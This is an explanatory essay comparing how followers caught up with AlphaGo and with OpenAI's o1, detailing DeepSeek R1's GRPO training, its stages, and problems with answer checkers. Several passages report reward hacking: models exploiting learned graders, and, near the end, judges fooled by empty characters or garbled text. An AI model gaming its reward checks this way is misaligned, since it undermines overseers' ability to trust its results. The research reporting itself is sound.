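Users' opinions give some further support. Chatbot Arena, a public site, shows people two models' replies to the same request and asks which they prefer. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of replies. The votes measure what people like in a reply, which may have little to do with solving hard problems, but voters did not know which company's model they were choosing.

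R1 had therefore caught up with o1 in checkable subjects, but OpenAI was already testing a considerably better model. It had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, and reported a score of 96.7 per cent on AIME 2024. OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025, so o1 was still the best reasoning model that outsiders could use when R1 matched it.

### Rediscovery, pursuit or imitation

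DeepSeek might have found the method on its own, worked towards a result that OpenAI had shown to be possible, or trained on OpenAI's outputs. These possibilities can all be partly true.

DeepSeek had part of the method before o1. Its researchers published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm later used to train R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. GRPO scores each of a model's answers by comparing it with the model's other answers to the same question. DeepSeek's R1 paper credits Junxiao Song with proposing the algorithm and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. It credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewarding only the outcome makes long chains of thought emerge. The paper does not say when they found this, though it is closer to what made o1 new.

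The paper also describes failed attempts. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming noticeably more accurate on AIME. The team saw large gains only when it moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more. It also tried grading individual steps and searching through possible solutions as AlphaGo had searched through moves, and abandoned both for large-scale training. These failures suggest that DeepSeek had to work out the method for itself, since a company that had obtained OpenAI's recipe could have avoided at least some of them.

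OpenAI's announcement may still have encouraged DeepSeek, which was clearly paying attention to o1 by November, when it advertised its own preview by comparing it with o1-preview. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek would have made the same investment anyway. Given its work on GRPO, DeepSeek would probably have built a reasoning model eventually, though perhaps not by January 2025.

On 28 January 2025 Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1 and had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor, so his statement is good evidence about the method. But he credited DeepSeek with only "some" of the ideas and did not say where it got its data.

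A day later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had seen evidence of distillation, which it suspected DeepSeek had done. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so outsiders could not judge which outputs DeepSeek had supposedly used, how many, or whether they had gone into R1 or an earlier model.

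DeepSeek told the referees at *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the revised paper, completed in April 2025 or later, DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data included answers written by OpenAI's models and that its base model may have learned indirectly from stronger models.

DeepSeek's denial of deliberate use in that passage refers to the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining, and DeepSeek adds that the base model's data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books. Neither statement covers the later training of the chat model DeepSeek-V3. R1 reused some of the chat model's training examples for tasks such as writing and factual questions, and DeepSeek also used the chat model to tidy up the reasoning examples that R1 learned from before its reinforcement learning.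 OpenAI's outputs could have reached R1 through the chat model without contradicting either statement, though there is no public evidence that they did.

The dates are evidence against copying from o1 in particular. The base model's data ended in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, so the OpenAI answers on those web pages came from earlier models, which did not produce o1's kind of long reasoning. A competitor could collect o1's final answers and summaries, but not the hidden reasoning it would most have wanted to imitate. R1-Zero reached 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024 without training on any worked examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

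DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Qwen had released in August 2024, too early for it to have learned from o1. After about 10,000 training steps, the model solved 22.3 per cent of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025 the figures were 18.1 and 4.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a large improvement without any text from o1. However, the small model ended far below R1's 79.8 per cent, so the experiment does not show that R1 reached its score this way. It also does not rule out help from the outputs of older OpenAI models.

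Access to a reasoning model's chains of thought would have made a large difference. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning solutions from its own pipeline, the model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0 per cent. Hiding o1's reasoning therefore probably protected it from the cheapest form of copying, but DeepSeek still trained a comparable model.

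The evidence best fits the view that DeepSeek developed most of the method itself while pursuing a result it knew was achievable. DeepSeek says that text from OpenAI's earlier models contributed to its base model, but nobody has measured how much. If the contribution was large, DeepSeek's speed is weaker evidence of how easily a company could build such a model without a leader to learn from.

### The lags side by side

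The table puts the two episodes together. The Go followers in it began from a published recipe, while o1's followers began from a demonstration.

| Starting point | Finishing point | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | | |
| AlphaGo paper, January 2016 | Zen wins a game against a former champion, November 2016 | about 10 months |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | ELF OpenGo released, 2 May 2018 | about 26 months |
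| AlphaGo Zero paper submitted, April 2017 | ELF OpenGo released, 2 May 2018 | about 13 months |
| AlphaGo Zero paper published, 19 October 2017 | Leela Zero's source code, 25 October 2017 | 6 days |
| AlphaGo Zero paper published, 19 October 2017 | ELF OpenGo released, 2 May 2018 | 195 days |
| **Reasoning models** | | |
| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, access only, 20 November 2024 | 69 days |
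| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, with weights, 27 November 2024 | 76 days |
| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | R1, with weights and most of the method, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| Full o1 released, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 days |
| o1-1217, 17 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 34 days |

The two shortest lags for R1 are misleading measures of how long copying took, because DeepSeek began its work before the full o1 went on sale. OpenAI had published scores for an early version of the full o1 in September, and DeepSeek already had a competitive preview in November. The 46 days matter commercially because they are how long OpenAI could sell o1 before customers had a free alternative that was about as good at mathematics.

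The most comparable lags in the two episodes are 195 days for ELF OpenGo and 130 days for R1. Each runs from a public announcement to the day outsiders could download a program of comparable or clearly superhuman strength. By that measure, reasoning models spread faster, although OpenAI had disclosed much less than DeepMind. DeepSeek had the advantage of a large pretrained model, which Facebook's Go team did not need, and the 130 days do not fully include that model's training. Once the model existed, the main reinforcement learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 together took about twelve days.

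Secrecy mainly delayed public knowledge of the training method. In Go, outsiders had the method from the first day and needed only the computation. With reasoning models, they waited 130 days for a detailed public account of a method that worked at o1's level, which came along with a finished model.

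## The two training loops, step by step

AlphaZero and R1-Zero both improve by making many attempts, checking the results with a program, and adjusting a neural network so that good attempts become more likely. AlphaZero searches before every move and trains its network to imitate the search. R1-Zero writes several complete answers to each question and learns from how their scores compare.

### AlphaZero's loop

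AlphaZero's network takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, **p**, for the possible moves. The other is a number, *v*, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). The network's parameters start out random, so neither output is informative at first.

Before each move, a Monte Carlo tree search runs 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not examined. It favours moves that the search has rarely tried, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to good positions so far. The network estimates the value of the new position, and the search averages this estimate into the value of each move that led there. After the last simulation, the program counts how often the search tried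 each move from the current position and converts the counts into probabilities, **π**.

These probabilities are usually better than the network's own, because the search examines positions that could follow each move. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The search finds that the opponent has a strong reply to the first move, so it tries that move 160 times, the second 560 times and the third 80 times. The search probabilities are then 20, 70 and 10 per cent. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging also helps, since the network's errors on individual positions tend to cancel out across a large part of the tree.

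The program plays both sides, picking each move at random according to **π**. At the start of each search, it adds some noise to the network's probabilities so that it occasionally explores moves the network gave low probabilities. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules, and the result, *z*, is −1, 0 or +1.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this loss:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

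The term $(z-v)^2$ is the squared error of the value estimate. If the estimate was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The term $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$ measures how badly the network predicted the search. It multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. In the three-move example it comes to 1.14, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

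The term $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ penalizes large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit quirks of its training games. The constant *c* sets the strength of the penalty.

As the network improves, the next search starts from a better point and produces a better target for the network. DeepMind updated the network 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time. For Go, this took 34 hours and 21 million games. DeepMind kept nearly all settings the same for chess and shogi, and *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

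### One update of R1-Zero

In R1-Zero the network is a language model, and each "move" is a token, which is a word or part of a word. For each update, DeepSeek took 32 questions and had the model write 16 answers to each, 512 in all. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning in one marked section and its final answer in another, but didn't tell it how to reason.

A program then computed each answer's reward, giving equal weight to correctness and to following the format. DeepSeek avoided neural-network graders because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

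DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm turns the rewards into an update. AlphaZero's training minimises a loss, whereas GRPO maximises an objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_i\mid q)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

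Here π stands for a language model, not for search probabilities as in AlphaZero's loss. The other symbols are:

- $q$ is a question, and $o_1,\dots,o_G$ are the answers the model wrote to it. DeepSeek used $G=16$.
- $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, would write answer $o_i$.
- $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$ is the slightly older version of the model that actually wrote the answers.
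- $\rho_i$ is the ratio of those two probabilities. A ratio of 1.1 means that training has made the answer 10 per cent more likely since the model wrote it.
- $r_i$ is the reward for answer $o_i$.
- $A_i$ is the answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the average for that question, measured in standard deviations.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the range within which the "clip" function leaves the ratio unchanged. Outside that range, the function replaces the ratio with the nearest limit.
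- $\pi_{ref}$ is a reference model, an earlier copy of the model in training.
- $D_{KL}$ measures how far the current model has moved from the reference model. DeepSeek estimates it as $\pi_{ref}/\pi_\theta-\log(\pi_{ref}/\pi_\theta)-1$, which is zero when the two models give an answer the same probability.
- $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts. DeepSeek used 0.001.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over questions and over the answers sampled for them.

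If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, unless the answers earn different rewards for format. Either way, the model learns nothing about solving problems from that question.

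The ratio matters because the model changes as it trains on a set of answers. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model once per batch, so by the last batch the model had changed 15 times since writing the answers.

Clipping limits these changes. For the first round of reinforcement learning on R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which allows ratios from −9 to 11. Only the upper limit matters, because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. The "min" in the formula means this limit applies only to answers with a positive advantage. Once such an answer has become 11 times as likely, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a smaller ε can cut off learning from many tokens, while a larger one can make training unstable.

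DeepSeek penalized the model for moving away from a reference model, but replaced that reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's change without permanently keeping it close to its starting point.

GRPO's main saving is that it doesn't need a value network, because it only compares finished answers to the same question. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, usually trains one, about the same size as the main model, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later correct a mistake and change its conclusion.

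Dropping the value network mainly reduced the computing and tuning needed, and did less to improve the results. In a test on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but nearly as well after DeepSeek tuned it. A follower that didn't know about GRPO could therefore probably have reached similar results with PPO, using more computing and tuning.

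### The 10,400-step run

DeepSeek repeated the update 10,400 times, going through the set of questions 1.6 times and using about 5.3 million answers. On AIME 2024, the model's pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

The answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, without any reward for length. Words that suggest checking or doubt, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. Longer answers gave the model room to try another approach after a failure, and an answer with a corrected mistake received the same reward as one with no mistakes.

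DeepSeek intervened once in a way that affected length, by raising the limit on answers from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 after step 8,200. Both accuracy and length jumped when the limit changed. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became much more common after about step 8,000. DeepSeek describes a sudden increase in its use as an "aha moment", but some of the increase may reflect the higher limit.

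The run was long by the standards of the time. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), published the day after R1's release, compares it with Tülu 3, an open training project at the American research institute Ai2. Tülu 3's models normally trained for hundreds of reinforcement learning steps, but the largest models Ai2 was about to release had trained for only about 50. A team that stopped that early would have seen only a small part of what R1-Zero's method could do.

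### The stages that produced R1

DeepSeek used R1-Zero to make the more readable R1 in four stages:

1. DeepSeek collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the base model to imitate these examples, which produced a model called Dev1.
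2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an additional reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. This produced Dev2.
3. It had the model from the second stage write many solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on the whole collection to produce Dev3.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps, using checkable problems throughout. In the last 400 steps it also used rewards from models that judged how helpful and harmless a reply was. The result was R1.

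The table shows four of DeepSeek's test scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a test in which a language model judges replies to open-ended requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 70.7% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 71.2% | 62.1% |
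| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 71.5% | 87.6% |

The first stage lowered scores by nearly 19 points on AIME and 10 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek blames the small number of examples. Later stages recovered all the loss in mathematics but only about half of it in science, which explains why R1 scored below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek calls the last stage's improvements in code and mathematics marginal, though the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points.

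DeepSeek started both the first and the third stage from the original base model, not from the model it had just trained. R1 therefore gained R1-Zero's skill by training on written solutions rather than by inheriting R1-Zero's parameters. Dev3 reached 78.1 per cent on AIME just by imitating such solutions, so anyone with a similar base model and the same text could have skipped most of the reinforcement learning. Interconnects expected other researchers to do this with R1's answers instead of R1-Zero's.

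### Where R1-Zero departs from self-play

R1-Zero keeps AlphaZero's idea of learning from checked results but lacks most of the machinery around it.

| | AlphaZero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random parameters | a pretrained language model |
| Source of problems | games against itself | a fixed set of questions |
| Exploration | 800 simulations before every move | 16 complete answers per question |
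| Value network | yes | no, only the average reward of the 16 answers |
| Feedback | a target for each move and the game's result | one advantage for the whole answer |
| Difficulty | rises as the opponent improves | stays as the question set made it |

R1-Zero's feedback is much less precise than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's search gives the network a separate target for every position, so the network can learn good moves even from games it went on to lose. R1-Zero applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, even when the answer contains a long detour before the correct solution. The method works because a useless detour should appear in wrong answers as often as in right ones, so the rewards and penalties for it roughly cancel over many attempts.

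One side has to win in Go, so every game AlphaZero plays against itself gives the network both a winning and a losing side to learn from, however good the program has become. R1-Zero's questions, by contrast, don't get harder as the model improves. If it solves a question 95 per cent of the time, all 16 answers will be right in 44 per cent of the groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. At 99 per cent, the share rises to 85 per cent. The model also learns nothing when all 16 answers are wrong, as they usually are for very hard questions.

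R1-Zero's results on MATH, the set of competition problems, fit this pattern. On the three easiest of its five levels, accuracy quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55 to 90 per cent during training. Questions as easy as those in the first three levels would have contributed little to later training, so a developer who wants to keep training has to find harder questions that a program can still check.

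### DeepSeek's attempts at search and step grading

DeepSeek did try to copy more of the method behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It prompted the model to mark the steps of its reasoning, so that a tree search could explore different next steps. A pretrained value model guided the search towards promising steps. DeepSeek then trained both models on the solutions the search found, and repeated the process.

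DeepSeek gives two reasons why this failed to keep improving the model. One is the number of possible continuations. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, including a pass, while a language model chooses each token from thousands. *Learning to Play* estimates that chess has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible positions. A 160-token passage with two sensible choices for each token has more possible versions than that. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each step, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions.

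The other reason R1-Zero doesn't use tree search is that each step of the search depends on a value model, and DeepSeek found it difficult to train one that could judge partial solutions accurately. A Go position contains nearly everything relevant to who will win, but a half-finished chain of thought may look hopeless and still end in the right answer, because the model can go back and correct itself. This difficulty is also why DeepSeek preferred GRPO, which doesn't need a value network, to PPO.

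DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer and could in principle have made R1-Zero's feedback more precise. DeepSeek lists three problems. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Steps are also hard to check, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels take too much work. And once a model does the grading, the model in training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, so the developer has to keep retraining the grader. Go has none of these problems, because each step is a move and the rules determine who wins.

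DeepSeek says these failures don't rule out building good reasoning models with either method. It found that tree search guided by a pretrained value model can improve a finished model's answers, and that process reward models are good at picking the best of several answers. It published no scores for the failed experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether the methods failed completely or gave too little improvement for the extra computing.

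### How Go shaped the guesses about o1

Other researchers had the same idea in late 2024. OpenAI had not explained how o1 learned to write its chains of thought, and one well-known possibility was AlphaGo Zero's method, in which search finds good solutions and the network learns to imitate them.

In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) described an attempt to replicate o1 that began when o1-preview came out and ran to 8 October. They mainly combined a process reward model with a tree of reasoning steps that included wrong turns. They then turned the tree into a single long text, with the mistakes and backtracking left in, and trained a model to imitate such texts. They called this "journey learning", in contrast to "shortcut learning" from solutions that go straight to the answer.

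With 327 training examples, journey learning beat shortcut learning on 500 MATH problems by 8.4 and 8.0 percentage points for two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Qin and colleagues believed they had decoded the most crucial part of o1's technology. R1-Zero's results suggest they were right about the value of leaving mistakes in the text. But R1-Zero began to correct itself during reinforcement learning without prepared examples of self-correction, so the tree and the step grader were not necessary.

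In November the same project published a second report, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), whose subtitle includes "Surpassing O1-preview through Simple Distillation". Two months after the launch, one of the first open attempts had switched from reconstructing OpenAI's method to training on a stronger model's outputs. The report also proposed a 100-point scale for rating how openly replication projects document their work.

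The most detailed roadmap, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), came out in December, a month before R1. It cited AlphaGo Zero as a prominent example of how search and learning can reinforce each other. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues guessed that OpenAI used search to produce o1's training data, because search finds better solutions than simple sampling. They also expected rewards for intermediate steps to play a large part. Of the 30 entries in their table of earlier search methods for language models, 12 used Monte Carlo tree search, so the roadmap reflected what many academics were already working on.

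Zeng and colleagues did not expect o1 to use a tree when answering users. The examples in OpenAI's post looked like one continuous attempt that the model kept revising, and a tree search over such long texts would have taken a lot of computation. R1 also answers in one continuous attempt, without a tree. Their guess that o1's training used tree search is harder to judge, because they counted sampling several answers and picking the best as a simple kind of tree search. R1-Zero's groups of 16 answers come close to that definition. But Zeng and colleagues explicitly expected training to use something better than sampling, and R1-Zero used only sampling.

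R1's success without tree search or step grading doesn't reveal how OpenAI trained o1.

Some people doubted the search theory before R1. According to Interconnects, efforts to replicate o1 were already moving strongly away from explicit search, especially while the model is answering, and there were rumours that OpenAI used reinforcement learning without first training on worked examples. This account dates from after R1 settled the matter, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. According to the newsletter, the field had until then relied on "potentially misleading blog posts".

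Nobody appears to have measured how much time labs lost to the analogy with Go, but it probably did not delay the leading followers by much. DeepSeek places its failed attempts in the early stages of the project, and it had a competitive preview running 69 days after o1-preview, so any detour after OpenAI's announcement must have been shorter than that. Moonshot also trained its model without a search tree or a step grader.

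The analogy may have hurt academic groups more, since some of them spent the autumn building trees and graders. But plain reinforcement learning would not necessarily have worked for them either. Qin and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models, and DeepSeek's early runs at that size did not improve AIME scores. Qin's group also said from the start that it did not aim to match o1, given its limited information and resources. Lack of computing power and of a strong base model probably held such groups back more than a wrong theory did.

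AlphaGo Zero played better after training without human games. DeepSeek likewise skipped the usual training on human-written solutions, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Followers who took this lesson from AlphaGo Zero did better than those who copied its search method.

*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) brings trees back into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and cites other recent work that uses a tree to decide which parts of an answer deserve credit. If two answers share a beginning and only one succeeds, the difference must lie after the point where they split. Such a tree could make the feedback more precise without a model that grades each step.

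### Models that set their own problems

The closest equivalent to self-play for a reasoning model is to have it write its own questions, but this requires a way to determine the correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by using short computer programs, because running a program shows what it does.

One language model plays two roles, proposer and solver. As the proposer, it might write a program that adds the two smallest numbers in a list and choose 5, 1, 3 as the input. The computer runs the program and records the output, 4. The solver then has to work out one part of this triplet of program, input and output from the others. It may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives the output, or reconstruct the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The computer then checks the solver's response.

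The solver earns 1 for a correct response. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds in several attempts at the task:

$$r_{propose}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r_{solve}=0 \text{ or } \bar r_{solve}=1\\ 1-\bar r_{solve} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar r_{solve}$ is the solver's success rate. If the solver makes eight attempts at a task, the proposer's reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four, and 0 for none or eight. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty.

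The rule restores the rising difficulty that R1-Zero lacks. When the solver masters a type of task, the proposer no longer gets any reward for it and has to propose harder ones. The rule also excludes tasks on which every attempt gets the same reward, which would be useless in GRPO.

The researchers tested the method on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their models scored an average of 1.8 percentage points higher across mathematics and programming than earlier models trained by reinforcement learning without worked solutions, but the earlier models had learned from tens of thousands of questions collected by people. Training on these programming tasks also improved mathematics scores, by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points for two 7-billion-parameter models. Specialised programming models trained on human-collected questions gained only 0.65 points on average.

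Larger models benefited more. Programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. DeepSeek also saw reinforcement learning work better on larger models, but three sizes are too few to predict the effect on a model as large as R1.

Absolute Zero is still far from AlphaZero. "Zero data" means that people supplied no training tasks or solutions, but the models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code. The 1.8-point advantage over models trained on human-collected questions shows that model-generated tasks can replace those questions, but not that they work much better. The proposer may also earn rewards for tasks that are hard but teach little, such as tedious calculations. In Go, any position that helps a player win is relevant by definition, whereas skill at predicting the output of odd programs matters only if it carries over to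 other problems.

The training also led a version based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to occasionally produce chains of thought that the researchers found concerning. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended further work on safety. When a model chooses its own tasks, people have less control over what it practises.

Other projects look for different sources of rising difficulty. *RLVE* (2025) scales up reinforcement learning with adaptive environments whose results a program can check. It cites SPIRAL, which trains language models through self-play on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. SPIRAL is the closest of these to AlphaZero's approach because the model again has an opponent that improves along with it, but it uses the games only to teach more general reasoning. By April 2026 there was also a survey on the shortage of training data,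 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026), which cites work on generating problems to suit the model that has to solve them.

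## Verifiable rewards and the rules of Go

AlphaZero got both its positions and its rewards from the rules of Go. Beyond the rules, Silver and colleagues gave the program only minor information, such as the grid layout of the board and the typical number of legal moves.

DeepMind scored Go games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short formal version of the rules of Go. Each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that connects only to their stones. Human players usually stop before capturing all the dead stones and agree on which ones are dead, which takes judgment. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, a stone counts unless the opponent has captured it, so a program can score any position mechanically.

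These rules are public, so outsiders had the same reward as DeepMind from the first day. They cover every possible position and always give the same result, and applying them takes almost no computing compared with running the network. They are also easy to vary. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) says that KataGo's training switched at random between scoring systems and between rules on repeated positions, and drew White's compensation for moving second from a bell curve centred on 7 points. KataGo's author could change the reward by changing a setting, without collecting any data.

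The programs that check a reasoning model's answers are also public and take little compute to run, but developers first have to collect the questions and test cases.

### DeepSeek's problem set

*DeepSeek-R1* divides the questions for reinforcement learning into five groups.

| Group | Questions | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | final number, expression or equation matches the stored answer |
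| Programming | 17,000 | code passes the tests |
| Science | 22,000 | chosen option is correct |
| Logic | 15,000 | chosen option or number is correct |
| General requests | 66,000 | score from a learned reward model |

The first four groups, whose answers a program can check, add up to 80,000 questions, but the true number is uncertain. The paper's text mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems in addition to 17,000 contest problems, while its table seems to include both kinds in the 17,000. The settings for R1-Zero's run imply a larger set, since 10,400 steps at 32 questions per step use 332,800 questions. If that was 1.6 passes through the set, as DeepSeek reports, the set contained about 208,000. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so anyone repeating the run has to guess how many questions to collect.

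The mathematics questions come from exams and competitions up to the level of international Olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. The science questions are all multiple-choice, and nearly half are about chemistry. Some of the logic questions are synthetic puzzles, such as combining given numbers to make 24. These puzzles are the part of the set most like Go, since a program can produce new ones almost without limit.

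Contest programming needed more preparation because the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder don't publish their test cases. For 7,655 problems from these sites, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V2.5 write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek discarded tests that correct human submissions failed, then selected tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. Building the verifier therefore required a capable language model and an archive of human submissions.

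### Open problem sets and the work of filtering them

Other groups have since published larger sets. *Big-Math* (2025) offers over 250,000 mathematics questions with checkable answers, including multiple-choice questions rewritten so that the model must produce the answer itself. *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on harder problems and excludes any that overlap with common tests. In their survey of R1 replications, Zhang and colleagues also list II-Thought, which has 342,000 questions on mathematics, science, code and riddles.

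Much of the public material is unsuitable for training. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) started with about 1.07 million mathematics problems from four public collections and kept 62,000, about 6 per cent, after removing proofs, duplicates and other problems that were either too easy or hard to check.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) ended up with about 49,000 problems. Some of its source material contained errors from scanning and text extraction, so the team had R1 attempt each question up to eight times and kept the question only if R1's most common answer matched the stored one. This removes faulty questions but also good ones that R1 couldn't solve, and it makes the follower's problem set depend on the leader's model.

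The problems also have to suit the model in training, since GRPO provides no training signal from a question when every attempt gets the same reward. For *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral had an existing model write 16 solutions to each problem, and dropped the problems it never solved or solved too often. Mistral trained a stronger model on the rest, then used it to filter the whole original collection again, which could recover problems that had been too hard for the first model. A developer can therefore use a public problem set instead of collecting problems, but still has to select the ones that suit its own model.

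### Errors in checking mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used answer checkers on problems from four training sets. It used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, since these agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples. More than 99 per cent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, and up to 22 per cent on a harder set. A checker might reject "180 minutes", for example, because the stored answer is "3 hours".

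The problem grows as models improve, because stronger models solve questions with more complicated answers. It is also worse outside mathematics. One of the checkers recognised only 47 per cent of the correct answers to a set of general science questions.

Many such errors have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewritten answers. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures. Another allowed a relative error of 0.01 per cent, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

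Xin's figures show where checkers are weak, but not how many rewards are wrong in a real training run, because models write these variants less often than they appear in Xin's test. AIME avoids most of these problems because its answers are short whole numbers. That makes it unusually well suited to this kind of training, so R1's AIME results don't show how well the method works with messier answers.

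A language model can catch some of the wrongly rejected answers. Huang and colleagues added a small model, distilled from R1, to recheck every answer that the ordinary checker rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 57.3 per cent on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 per cent with the ordinary checker alone, and training took about a quarter longer. *TinyV* (2025) uses a small model for the same purpose and also reports better training.

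Making the judge more accurate did not reliably help. When Huang and colleagues trained their small judge to check answers, it did better on labelled examples, but the best model trained with it averaged only 55.6 per cent. They found that judges trained this way were more vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. Empty characters or garbled text could fool every judge they tested that wrote out its reasoning, while judges that returned only a verdict were harder to fool.

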